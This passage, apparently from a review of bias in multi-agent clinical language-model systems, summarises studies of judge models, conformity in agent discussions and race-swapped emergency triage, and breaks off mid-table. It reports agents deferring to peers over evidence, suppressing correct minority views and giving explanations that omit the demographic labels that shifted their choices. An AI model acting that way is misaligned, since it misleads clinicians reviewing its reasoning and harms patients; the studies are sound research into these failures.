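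All the CAMP specialists run on the arbitrator's model, so self-preference might make the arbitrator trust them all too much, but it would not favour one over another. If each specialist ran on a different model, the arbitrator might favour the one that shared its own. In the same study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, so a specialist that writes longer reasons might also have more influence.

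Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 studies of language models used as judges in healthcare in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*. Thirty-six did not test the judge for any bias, and only one tested for demographic bias. The researchers also warn that a judge may miss the errors of a system built on a similar model. High agreement between the two could mean that both are right or that both lack the same knowledge.

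Judges can also introduce errors. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), they sometimes misdescribe an answer or invent a flaw in it. In CAMP, such an error could lead the judge to reject a correct minority argument. Adding judges may not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five model judges matched clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges into a jury brought limited improvement.

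The CAMP paper also tests a simpler system in which a judge, an extra model call, chooses among candidate predictions. Macro F1 was lower with this judge than with majority voting on Llama-3.1-70B (83.13 vs. 85.84), but higher on GPT-OSS-20B (75.98 vs. 74.00) and Gemma-3-27B (82.22 vs. 78.17). Lu and colleagues do not report results for a version of CAMP that settles conflicts by majority vote, so it is unclear how much of CAMP's accuracy comes from arbitration.

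### Debate compared with a final judge

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra agents make a judge more or less biased. The task was to score two answers to the same prompt to decide which was better. In the debate design, a judge scored the answers, and a critic that was encouraged to disagree responded. The judge could then revise its scores, and the exchange continued for three rounds.

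In the other design, two to four models judged the answers separately, and a final model, the meta-judge, read their judgements and either selected one or wrote its own conclusion. CAMP's arbitrator is closer to a meta-judge that writes its own conclusion.

Ma and colleagues changed the prompt in four ways and measured how often the verdict stayed the same:

- **Position:** they reversed the order of the two answers.
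- **Length:** they made one answer longer without trying to improve it.
- **Majority-following:** they added a statement that most people preferred one of the answers.
- **Reasoning:** they asked the judge to work through the task before judging.

The results show how a second layer of judgement responds when something irrelevant affects the first, although none of these biases is demographic. The table gives the share of unchanged verdicts for GPT-4o-mini on 480 pairs of answers.

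| Design | Position | Length | Majority-following | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 79.3% | 71.6% | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| Debate with a copy of itself, after three rounds | 64.8% | 59.8% | 70.4% | 71.9% |
| Meta-judge selects from four judgements | 82.3% | 72.9% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Meta-judge writes its own conclusion from four judgements | 81.9% | 76.2% | 77.7% | 83.7% |

Debate made verdicts less consistent in every pairing of models, and most of the drop came in the first round. But the measure can't separate bias from run-to-run variation, and a long exchange with a critic that is encouraged to disagree gives a verdict more chances to change at random.

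The meta-judge did much better than debate but not clearly better than a single judge. Across all the settings tested, its verdicts were slightly less consistent than a single judge's, usually by no more than two percentage points. The exception was answer order, to which the meta-judge became less sensitive when it had a larger pool of judgements. Those pools combined different models, whereas CAMP's specialists all use the same model.

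The researchers also added an agent designed to be unaffected by the order of the answers. As the critic in a debate, this agent raised GPT-4o-mini's position consistency to 83.1% after three rounds. It made little difference as a judge in the meta-judge's pool. When the meta-judge had to select one judgement, it did not favour the unbiased agent's. CAMP's arbitrator might likewise fail to identify the least biased specialist.

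### Does identity affect a model's judgement?

The most direct medical test is *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025. Four models graded medical answers from a "female doctor" or a "male doctor", and the doctor's gender made no significant difference.

All four models were better at rejecting wrong answers than at endorsing correct ones. The difference was about 9 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and more than 40 for GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. An arbitrator with this tendency would reject many correct diagnoses that the specialists disagreed about. Even if it were equally strict with every patient, it would do more harm to a group whose correct diagnoses the specialists disputed more often.

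The study also varied the patient's gender and ethnicity and found no significant effect on accuracy, with or without a system that retrieved medical texts. But in that part, the model answered the questions itself and did not judge anyone else's reasoning.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of labels outside medicine. Six models, including CAMP's backbone Gemma-3-27B, chose between two answers to a factual question or between two stories. The researchers gave the two texts invented labels, such as "male" and "female" for their authors, and then swapped the labels.

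Gender labels shifted the judges' choices by at most about six percentage points, and ethnicity labels also had small effects, with no consistent direction. With 100 pairs per test, these shifts could be due to chance. Labels for the author's education had much larger effects, up to 74 points for one model on the stories. On the factual questions, GPT-4o's choices shifted 18 points towards answers labelled as coming from an expert rather than an unknown source. The expert-label result is the most relevant to CAMP, whose specialists have professional titles but no stated gender or race.

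The judge's assigned identity may also matter. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B rated the patient's gender as relevant in none of the neurology cases when assigned a female identity, 33.3% when assigned a male one and 50% when its gender was unspecified. GPT-4.1's rate was 16.7% in all three conditions. These percentages are consistent with a sample of six cases, so the differences for Llama may reflect only two or three answers.

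None of these experiments changed the patient's demographics while keeping the specialists' arguments fixed. A researcher could do this in CAMP by saving one set of votes, quotes and reasons, then running the arbitration step twice, changing only the demographics in the note between runs.

### Suppressed minorities and false consensus

The best evidence on how medical agent teams handle disagreement comes from MedAgentAudit, which Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They collected 3,600 execution logs from six multi-agent systems, including MedAgents, and identified ten recurring kinds of failure by studying 720 of the logs. Two clinical experts then labelled another 360 logs and found no other kinds.

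The researchers next used a model to look for these failures in 14,400 cases, made up of medical questions with or without images. The table shows five of the ten failures.

| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence | 98.42% |
| An agent does not use the specialist knowledge its role calls for | 42.73% |
| The final step relies on an agent's role instead of checking the evidence | 28.76% |
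| The final step ignores contradictions between the agents' reasons | 5.48% |
| An incorrect majority suppresses a correct minority view | 5.11% |

The rates are approximate. When medical experts checked 200 of the model's positive findings, they disagreed with 48.

In one suppressed-minority case, a radiology agent correctly saw enlarged ventricles on a brain scan, but the final step kept the answer of two agents who had read them as normal. This is the reverse of the mastitis case. The 5.11% figure understates how often the final step fails when it has a chance to correct the majority, because it is a share of all audited cases, not just those with a correct minority.

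Correct minorities lost more often in later rounds, at a rate of about 4% in the first round and 17% to 19% in the second and third. Reliance on an agent's role also rose, from 35.30% at the first synthesis step to 68.75% at the third. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a bias that strengthens over the rounds. Selection may explain part of it, because systems such as MedAgents stop early when the agents agree, which leaves harder cases for later rounds. CAMP arbitrates only once. HealthcareAgent, which also combines opinions once, relied on an agent's role in 10.6% of cases, compared with 49.44% for MedAgents.

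Zhu and colleagues use "false consensus" to mean agreement that does not come from independent checks of the evidence. In one case, three specialists chose the same answer but used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The agent that combined their views dismissed the conflict as a difference in terminology. CAMP could miss such a conflict because a diagnosis with three KEEP votes never reaches the arbitrator, whatever the reasons for those votes.

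None of the ten failures is specific to a demographic group, but a general failure can still affect groups unequally. If bias leaves the correct view in the minority more often for women than for men, an arbitrator that suppresses correct minority views at the same rate for everyone will cause more missed diagnoses among women.

### Do written reasons make decisions transparent?

Lu and colleagues present CAMP's voting records and arbitration explanations as a "transparent decision audit" that may help clinicians review its output. The records are useful because they let a reviewer see whether a diagnosis went to arbitration, who dissented and whether the quotes appear in the note, none of which a majority vote alone provides.

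The paper also warns that these records can seem clear without being clinically valid. A model's reasoning can be "fluent yet factually incorrect", and clinicians may rely on it too heavily.

Even factually correct reasons can leave out what influenced a decision. Wang and colleagues reran one of their team designs with two models and asked every agent to explain its triage decision. The team's final triage level differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 paired runs. None of the 1,983 explanations for those decisions mentioned race. Random variation probably caused some of the differences, but it less easily explains why both models gave the Black versions more urgent triage overall.

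Marioriyad and colleagues found mismatches between models' explanations and the effects of demographic labels on their choices. On the stories, labels for the author's age shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 29 percentage points, but age never appeared in its explanations. On the factual questions, ethnicity appeared in 25% of Gemma-3-27B's explanations, although the ethnicity labels caused no net shift in its choices. Searching explanations for demographic words could therefore miss labels that affected a model's choices and flag labels that had no net effect.

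An arbitrator could show sex bias without mentioning sex. If a man and a woman both had an abnormal heart tracing and a normal blood test, it could accept one patient's diagnosis because of the tracing and reject the other's because of the blood test. Either explanation would look reasonable in a single patient's record, so a reviewer would see the inconsistency only by comparing the two records.

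## What happens to a shared bias when agents read one another's answers?

A small bias that agents share can grow when they read one another's answers and revise their own. In some experiments it grew until nearly every agent gave the same biased answer, while in others it shrank or barely changed.

CAMP's specialists vote separately, so they can't influence one another's answers, but agents in MedAgents and in the group discussions of MDAgents can. In those two systems, answers are independent only at the start, so the formulas for independent voting stop applying once the discussion begins.

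### A model of group opinion

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model that physicists developed for magnets and social scientists later applied to opinions. Suppose each agent must accept or reject a diagnosis. Count an acceptance as +1 and a rejection as −1, and let *m* be the average over the group. An even split gives *m* = 0, and unanimous acceptance gives *m* = 1. The average in the next round is

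*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[*β*(*J* × *m*(*t*) + *h*)].

- ***h*, the initial lean:** how strongly an agent favours one answer before it reads any others. A negative value favours rejection.
- ***J*, conformity:** how strongly the group's last answers pull each agent towards them.
- ***β*, the inverse of noise:** how reliably an agent gives the answer it favours. When *β* is close to 0, agents answer almost at random. For language models, Okawa sets *β* to 1/*T*, where *T* is the sampling temperature.
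- **tanh:** an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. It hardly changes numbers close to 0.

With *β* = 1 and *h* = 0.05, an agent on its own accepts the diagnosis 52.5% of the time. The table shows how the group's average develops at two levels of conformity.

| Round | *m* when *J* = 0.5 | *m* when *J* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (separate answers) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
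| 5 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Settled | 0.10 | 0.88 |

At 0.10, about 55% of the agents accept the diagnosis. At 0.88, about 94% do, although no agent's initial lean has changed.

The difference comes from the product *β* × *J*. Near an even split, each round multiplies the group's lean by about *βJ* and adds *βh*. If *βJ* is below 1, the effect of earlier rounds fades and the lean settles near *βh*/(1 − *βJ*), which is 0.10 in the first example. If *βJ* is above 1, the lean grows every round until almost all the agents agree. Adding noise, which lowers *β*, can prevent this. With *J* still at 1.5, halving *β* to 0.5 brings the lean back down to about 0.10.

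### When consensus widens a demographic gap

Conformity strengthens correct leanings as well as biased ones. Okawa therefore splits *h* into two parts, one reflecting the task and the other bias. This helps show how discussion could change a gap between two versions of a patient.

Suppose a demographic bias adds 0.05 to the lean for one version and subtracts 0.05 for the other. The clinical evidence adds nothing in an ambiguous case, but in a clearer case it adds 0.5 towards accepting the diagnosis for both versions. Conformity is 1.5 and *β* is 1.

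| Case | One agent accepts, by version | Gap | Group accepts after discussion, by version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 52.5% and 47.5% | 5.0 points | 93.9% and 6.1% | 87.8 points |
| Clearer | 75.0% and 71.1% | 3.9 points | 98.2% and 97.7% | 0.5 points |

In the ambiguous case, the bias puts the two versions of the case on opposite sides of an even split of answers, and conformity widens the gap between them. In the clearer case, both versions start on the same side, and discussion nearly removes the gap. Independent voting has a similar pattern, but discussion can have a much larger effect because it compounds over the rounds.

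These figures describe very large groups. In a team of three, *m* can only be −1, −⅓, ⅓ or 1, and one agent's chance answer can shift the whole discussion, so Okawa adds a random term to the equation. Its size is roughly 1/√*N* for *N* agents that all read one another's answers, or about 0.3 for a team of ten. With this term, the sharp threshold at *βJ* = 1 becomes a gradual change. Developers of small multi-agent clinical systems therefore can't count on a level of conformity below which discussion has no effect on bias.

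### Okawa's experiments

Okawa first tested two practical tasks, each with seven rounds of discussion. In one, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each proposed how to invest $10,000, read the other proposals and revised their own. Okawa measured bias as the share of the money in US assets. In the other, six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged 148 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. The judges were biased if they favoured their own model's answers.

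At low temperatures, a modest initial bias became a consensus within one or two rounds. Teams at higher temperatures, such as 0.8 or 1.4, resisted this better, earned higher investment returns, and agreed more closely with human judges. The returns are weak evidence of better performance because they cover only about five weeks of market prices.

Lowering the temperature can increase the bias even if agents ignore one another (*J* = 0). In the equation, a drop from 1 to 0.1 raises *m* from 0.05 to 0.46, because each agent more often gives the answer it slightly favours. The growth of the bias from round to round is therefore better evidence of conformity than its final level.

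Okawa also ran simpler tests with no correct answer. In one, agents assigned a task, such as arranging food or coordinating security, to either "Jane" or "John". She directly adjusted the models' preference for one name and compared the results with the equation's predictions, which Llama 3.1 405B followed closely. At low temperature, a moderate preference became nearly unanimous within a few rounds. In a similar test with two neutral symbols, consensus was weaker when each agent saw fewer of the others' answers.

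The equation fits some models less well. Okawa estimated conformity from the discussions and found positive values for Llama and DeepSeek models but negative values for GPT models. A negative value means that agents tend to move away from the group's answer, which should weaken a shared bias. Yet teams of GPT-4.1 Nano reached a strong consensus at low temperature. Low temperature alone could explain this if the initial lean was strong enough, so the GPT results are weaker evidence that conformity is the cause.

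When agents discuss cases, the risk of a biased consensus would be highest at a temperature of 0, the setting used in CAMP. Raising the temperature would reduce that risk but make the team more likely to give the same patient different answers on different runs.

### Discussion in teams of different models

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, had teams of models discuss real people's records and compared the teams' performance for men and women. They built 20 teams of three different models. Twelve teams predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether a bank customer was a high credit risk.

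Discussion took two forms. In the "Memory" design, agents contributed to a discussion that all of them could read. In "Collective Refinement", each agent wrote a draft on its own, then revised it after reading the others' drafts. Discussion stopped when all three agents agreed, which they almost always did within five rounds.

The table shows three of the teams that predicted income. The figures are differences in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points.

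| Members | Gap for each member alone | Memory | Collective Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The team with Mistral Nemo had a larger gap than any of its members, while the team with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a smaller gap than any of its members. Madigan and colleagues conclude that developers can't predict a team's bias from its members' biases and must test the whole team.

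That advice is sensible, but some of the differences are small. The income test covered 488 people. If 160 of them were women, changing the predictions for three women could move the gap by almost two points, which is about the difference between the Mistral Nemo team and its most biased member.

Madigan and colleagues also told single agents not to give any reasoning but asked agents in a team to explain their answers, so some of the change in bias may come from this difference in instructions rather than from the discussion. They do not report a simple majority vote of the same three models, which would have separated the effect of combining answers from the effect of agents reading one another's answers.

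Across all the teams, discussion usually reduced bias slightly. For each team and each of its members, the researchers calculated

proportional change = (team's gap − member's gap) / member's gap.

The median change in the gap was negative on five of six measures in both datasets. The accuracy gap fell by a median of 3% for income and 8% for credit risk. Only the precision gap grew, by a median of 6% for income and 10% for credit risk.

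The increases were much larger than the typical reductions. At the 95th percentile, the accuracy gap grew by 38% for income and 45% for credit risk, and at the 99th it more than doubled for both. The precision gap for income grew about tenfold at the 99th percentile.

Proportional changes look extreme when the starting gap is close to zero. Alone, Grok 4 had a precision gap of 2.3 points, GPT-4.1 had one of 15.3, and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 27.7. In the Memory design, a team of all three had a gap of 25.6 points, which is a tenfold increase over Grok 4's gap but 8% smaller than Claude Sonnet 4's.

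There are also few comparisons at the extremes. Twelve teams of three members and two forms of discussion give 72 comparisons for income, so the 99th percentile depends on the one or two largest. The results show that large increases can happen, but they give a poor estimate of how often.

### Chains of agents

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, studied agents that answer in sequence. They adapted 70 scenarios from Discrim-Eval, Anthropic's test of discrimination in model decisions, so that each presented three people who differed in age, gender and race, and asked which person to prioritise. Each agent split 100% among the three people and gave a reason, which later agents read.

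Li and colleagues measured how unevenly each agent divided its preference with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. For three options, their calculation is equivalent to

Gini = ⅔ × (highest probability − lowest probability).

An even split gives 0. The table shows their results for chains of four identical agents, converted back into the average difference between the most and least favoured person.

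| Model | First agent | Fourth agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 points | 58 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 points | 28 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 points | 24 points |
| GPT-4o | 12 points | 16 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22 points | 18 points |

The difference grew for seven of the eight models tested and fell for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Giving the agents different professions or functions did not stop the overall growth. An agent that critically reviewed the earlier answers often reduced the difference for one step, but it usually grew again when the last agent summarised the discussion.

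A higher Gini coefficient does not always mean more bias, though. In one scenario, agents considered which of three patients, aged 50, 80 and 90, should get a kidney transplant. The first agent gave the 50-year-old 80% and the last gave 90%, citing life expectancy after the operation. Age is relevant to that decision, but the measure counts any preference as bias. The prompts also included blunter instructions to consider age, race and gender than a clinical prompt normally would.

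The people most favoured at the end of a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents tended to be younger, female or Black. Li and colleagues do not compare this with the first agent's choices, so it is unclear how much of the pattern came from the discussion.

The researchers also tested what happens when an agent reads a general statement that favours one group. In a visa scenario, a Gemini model split its preference 40–30–30 between applicants aged 40, 60 and 90. After they added a sentence saying that young people often produce innovations, the first agent's split was 60–30–10. The second agent read that answer and moved to 70–20–10, and the next two gave the same split. Most of the shift therefore came from the added sentence, and a smaller part came from reading a peer's answer. Agents making clinical predictions might react similarly to a stigmatising phrase in a note, but this was a single example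 about visas.

### Stereotypes in group discussion

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, used multiple-choice questions, each with two stereotyped answers and a correct answer of "unknown". Four agents answered separately, then discussed the question under instructions to cooperate, debate or compete. In some tests, agents represented social groups, including the two that the question was about.

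The main score is robustness, the share of discussions that end with no agent giving a stereotyped answer. The table shows results on one question set, BBQ, for agents that did not represent a social group, which is the setting closest to a clinical panel.

| Model | Single agent | Cooperation | Debate | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.1% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 59.6% | 64.1% | 53.2% |
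| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.8% | 39.4% | 43.3% | 38.6% |

The score is stricter for a team than for a single agent, because all four agents must avoid the stereotype. This weakens Nguyen and colleagues' interpretation of the lower scores as a sign that discussion amplifies bias. If four copies of Llama answered independently and each avoided the stereotype 66% of the time, all four would avoid it in only 19% of cases (0.66⁴). The teams did much better than that, perhaps because the agents make similar choices from the start or because discussion corrects some stereotyped answers.

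A better measure compares the number of biased agents before and after discussion. When agents represented the opposing groups in a question, the number of biased agents more than doubled for a small GPT model under cooperation and debate, and more than tripled for Qwen under competition. Most new bias appeared in the first round of discussion, and later rounds rarely removed it. Clinical agents do not usually represent social groups, so these figures probably overstate the effect in a medical team.

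Findings about the number of connections between agents are easier to apply to other systems. With five cooperating agents that represented opposing groups, robustness was higher when the agents were connected in a chain than when every agent read every other. It was 83.9% in a chain and 70.7% with full connection for Llama 3.1 70B, and 86.9% and 81.8% for GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues similarly found that bias grew more when agents read the whole history than when they read only the previous answer. This fits Okawa's model, in which the group's influence on each agent increases with the number of peers that agent reads.

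### Does mixing models reduce the bias?

Okawa appears to disagree with Li and colleagues about what happens to a shared bias when agents read one another's answers. Okawa compared teams of three identical models with mixed teams of GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. As she varied the initial bias, the final average *m* ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the identical-model teams but only from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed teams. She concludes that mixing models suppresses a biased consensus.

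Li and colleagues combined DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o-mini and concluded that mixing different models does not solve the problem. After four blocks of discussion, the Gini coefficient was 2.04 times its starting value for GPT-4o-mini alone, 1.20 times for DeepSeek-R1 alone and 1.44 times for the mixture.

These results are compatible. The mixed team in Li's test amplified bias less than the worse model, GPT-4o-mini, and more than the better one, DeepSeek-R1. Okawa's equation predicts roughly this result, since it averages the models' responses. The two papers differ mostly in what they compare the mixture with. Mixing helps a developer who would otherwise use GPT-4o-mini, but not one who would use DeepSeek-R1.

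Which model's bias grew more depends on the measure. In the simple chain, GPT-4o-mini had the larger proportional increase, but the gap between its most and least favoured person grew by 10 points, compared with 17 for DeepSeek-R1 (before rounding). DeepSeek-R1 started with much stronger preferences.

What the models differ in also matters. The table applies Okawa's equation to three large teams, with *β* = 1.

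| Team | Where *m* settles |
|---|---|
| All agents have *h* = 0.05 and *J* = 1.5 | 0.88 |
| All have *h* = 0.05, but half have *J* = 1.5 and half ignore their peers | 0.18 |
| All have *J* = 1.5, but half have *h* = 0.05 and half have *h* = −0.05 | About 0.86 or −0.86 |

Adding agents that ignore their peers largely prevents the consensus. If the added agents have the opposite bias instead, the group still reaches near-unanimity, but the answer it settles on is random, with no overall direction. Over many patients, the average allocation gap would be close to zero, but individual patients could still get different decisions in the two versions.

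Mixing different models in a team can't cancel a bias that they all share, such as the racial bias common to the five models that Wang and colleagues tested. Madigan's 20 teams all mixed different models, and some still had larger gaps between demographic groups than any of their members.

Okawa also tried mixing temperatures instead of models. For investments, the bias score fell from 0.918 when all agents used a temperature of 1.5 to 0.898 when they used 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. This reduction is about twice the margin of error reported for each score. For judging, the score fell from 0.895 to 0.876 with a wider mix, but this reduction is smaller than the margin reported for the single-temperature team, so it could be due to chance.

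### Deference and anonymous answers

Agents may follow a peer because its argument is better or simply because the answer came from someone else. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tried to separate these causes. They looked at cases in which two agents disagreed and measured two rates:

- **Conformity:** how often an agent switches to its peer's answer.
- **Obstinacy:** how often it keeps its own.

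In their model, an agent has a certain amount of belief in each possible answer and adds weight to the answers it reads. The difference between the two rates is then

conformity − obstinacy = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight on peer − weight on self)] / total belief.

The first bracket reflects the agent's assessment of the answers, and the second reflects whose answers they are, which Choi and colleagues call identity bias. If both agents are copies of the same model, the first bracket should average zero over many questions, so a large remaining difference suggests deference.

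A standard debate prompt labels one answer as the agent's own most recent opinion and the rest as the opinions of other agents. The proposed remedy is to remove these labels and present all the answers in random order. This needs no retraining.

The table shows conformity minus obstinacy on 272 questions from a professional medicine exam. A positive number means agents followed their peers more often than they kept their own answers.

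| Model | With labels | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.608 | 0.024 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.435 | 0.027 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.151 | −0.157 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.082 | −0.067 |

When answers were labelled by author, Qwen 2.5 32B switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. Without the labels, the rates were 51% and 49%. GPT-OSS-20B, one of CAMP's backbones, also deferred to its peers. Removing the labels did not balance the two rates for every model, since Llama went from favouring its peer's answer to favouring its own.

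One question described a 24-year-old woman with a mild fever, a dry cough and patchy shadows on both lungs. An agent correctly chose erythromycin, which treats a common cause of this kind of mild pneumonia, but its peer argued for amoxicillin. The agent gave up its answer when labels showed who had written each response. When the responses were anonymous, it compared both arguments and kept erythromycin.

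On the medical questions, anonymity made Qwen 2.5 32B agents 64% less likely to abandon a correct answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 15% less likely to correct a wrong answer. Overall accuracy across the benchmarks still hardly changed.

Giving agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, reduced identity bias without removing it. Agents did not defer more to a peer with a medical title. In a team based on Qwen 2.5 7B, they followed the "doctor" in 52% of disagreements and the general "assistant" in 64%. Anonymity reduced both rates by a third.

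Making the agents' answers anonymous would not hide the patient's demographics or change what the model has learned about them. In Okawa's terms, anonymity may lower *J*, but it would not change *h*. If every agent associates a woman's chest pain with anxiety, the agents can reach the same biased answer without deferring to one another.

In Choi's model, if all the agents start from the same beliefs, the expected probability of each answer stays the same from one round to the next, whether or not the answers have labels. Suppose each agent initially rejects a correct diagnosis 60% of the time. Discussion would make the agents more likely to agree, but on average they would still reject the diagnosis 60% of the time. In Okawa's model, strong conformity would raise the rejection rate above 60%.

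Growing agreement therefore can't show which model is right. The increase in Li's Gini coefficients fits both models. The growing number of biased agents in Nguyen's tests and the rising bias in Okawa's own experiments support Okawa's model, but neither result comes from medical cases.

### Would the same thing happen in a clinical team?

Most of this evidence comes from tasks outside medicine, including ones about investments, income, visas and social stereotypes. The non-medical evidence includes Ma and colleagues' finding that debate made judges less consistent. The main medical evidence comes from exam questions that Choi and colleagues used to study deference. None of these experiments gave a team the same patient case twice, changing only the patient's race or sex.

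A clinical team can amplify a demographic bias as Okawa describes only if its agents' initial lean depends on the patient's group and is large enough to matter beside the clinical evidence. Audits of single models suggest that this dependence varies by model, task and group. When the evidence is clear, discussion could move the answers for both versions of a patient towards the correct one and narrow the gap, as in the second row of the earlier example.

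The agents must then conform when they discuss real cases. Choi's results make this plausible for smaller models. But agents in Okawa's simplest tests saw only a list of one another's answers, while agents in a clinical team may read a long note, test results and detailed arguments. Specific evidence might make them less likely to follow the group, or persuasive but incomplete arguments might have the opposite effect.

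A short discussion could also limit the growth of a bias, unless the agents agree on the biased answer in the first round or two, as Okawa's teams did at low temperature. MedAgents allows at most five rounds and stops as soon as its experts agree. In the first worked example, the group with strong conformity had moved from 52.5% to about 77% acceptance by its fifth round, well short of its final 94%.

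## What happened when clinical teams judged the same patient under a different race or sex?

In *Disparity Laundering*, the most direct test so far, teams of agents triaged the Black version of an emergency patient as slightly more urgent than the White version. On average, the gap was about the same size after the agents discussed the case as it was in their separate answers. Wang and colleagues argue that teams hide a bias their members share inside a decision that looks like a neutral consensus, rather than filtering it out.

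### How the experiment worked

Wang and colleagues turned the structured fields of 120 emergency department visits in MIMIC-IV into short descriptions. They made five versions of each description, four labelled White, Black, Hispanic or Asian and one unlabelled. The versions differed only in this label, so "A 47-year-old male" became "A 47-year-old Black male".

Each team had five copies of one model, all with the same prompt to act as an emergency physician. Each agent returned six decisions without reasons: the ESI level, laboratory tests, imaging, admission, strength of pain relief and mental-health referral. The team then worked in three stages.

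1. The five agents answered separately.
2. In two rounds of debate, each agent saw some of its colleagues' latest decisions and could update its own.
3. In a synthesis step, a further call to the model, in the role of attending physician, read the case and the five final answers and committed the team's decision.

Only the topology of the debate varied:

- **SharedPool:** every agent reads all the others.
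- **Decentralized:** the agents form a ring, and each reads its two neighbours.
- **Layers:** the agents form a chain, and each reads only the one before it.
- **Centralized:** one hub agent reads the other four, and they read only the hub.

The five models were Phi-4, Mistral Small 3.1, MedGemma 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers tested each model in four topologies and ran each of the 20 combinations three times at a temperature of 0.7. This gave 360 pairs of Black and White decisions per combination, so a difference of one ESI level in a single pair moves the average gap by about 0.003.

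### The gap before and after discussion

The table shows how many ESI levels more urgent the triage was for the Black version of the patient, first in the five agents' separate answers (taking the median) and then in the committed decision.

| Model | SharedPool | Decentralized | Layers | Centralized | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.044 → 0.047 | 0.036 → 0.058 | 0.033 → 0.064 | 0.039 → 0.031 | 0.038 → 0.050 |
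| Mistral | 0.058 → 0.069 | 0.022 → 0.019 | 0.086 → 0.053 | 0.056 → 0.025 | 0.056 → 0.042 |
| MedGemma | 0.042 → 0.053 | 0.053 → 0.058 | 0.033 → 0.039 | 0.064 → 0.039 | 0.048 → 0.047 |
| Phi-4 | 0.025 → 0.025 | 0.014 → 0.025 | 0.031 → 0.039 | 0.031 → 0.042 | 0.025 → 0.033 |
| Llama | 0.061 → 0.039 | 0.053 → 0.044 | 0.050 → 0.061 | 0.047 → 0.050 | 0.053 → 0.049 |

The Black version received more urgent triage in all 20 combinations. Of the 60 runs, 57 had a gap in this direction and three had no gap. This is good evidence that the direction is consistent in these models, but the 20 results are not independent because every combination used the same 120 patients.

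The gap averaged 0.044 over all 20 combinations both before and after discussion, equivalent to moving one patient in 23 up by one level. This average combines changes in both directions. In the committed decisions, the two versions got different levels in about 8% of pairs. The Black version was rated more urgent in 438 pairs and the White version in 121, compared with 462 and 112 in the separate answers before discussion. Llama changed most. Its differing pairs fell from 110 to 70 after discussion, and the Black version was rated more urgent in all 70.

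These results contradict the idea that a team averages out the bias of its members. They don't show that teams generally make it worse.

### Did the topology matter?

Wang and colleagues conclude that every model has at least one topology that amplifies its bias, and that no topology is reliably safe. They count a combination of model and topology as amplifying if the committed gap is at least as large as the gap in the separate answers. Thirteen combinations meet this test, but one (Phi-4 with SharedPool) is a tie. In two others, the gap grew by 0.003, which is one level in one pair of decisions.

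The separate answers show how much the gap varies by chance, because the agents have not yet seen one another's answers and the topology can't affect them. Mistral's gap in the separate answers ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four topologies, a spread about twice the biggest change that followed discussion in any combination. Repeated runs also varied widely. MedGemma's committed gap with the Decentralized topology was 0.025 in one run and 0.083 in another.

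If discussion moved the gap up or down at random, each model would have four chances to show an increase, and all five models would show at least one about 72% of the time. Finding an amplifying topology for each model is therefore weak evidence that topology matters.

The paper also reports that the topology with the largest gap differs between models. The largest gap exceeds the next largest by two levels in 360 pairs for MedGemma, and by one for Phi-4. This study is too small to rank the topologies, though a larger one might show that some are safer than others.

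Disparities did not grow on average. This fits Choi's model of discussion, in which agents agree more over time without moving towards either answer. It fits less well with Okawa's model of strong conformity, unless larger disparities in ambiguous cases offset smaller ones in clear cases. Morla and colleagues had also predicted that disparities would grow as a system became more agent-like. They did not find this in their tests, but each test used only a single call to a model.

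### How two dissenting agents changed their answers

One published case shows how a team of agents can agree and still treat patients unequally. The patient was a 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest who had a fever two days after a procedure. Five Qwen3 agents discussed each demographic version of the case in the SharedPool topology.

| Stage | White version, ESI levels | Black version, ESI levels |
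|---|---|---|
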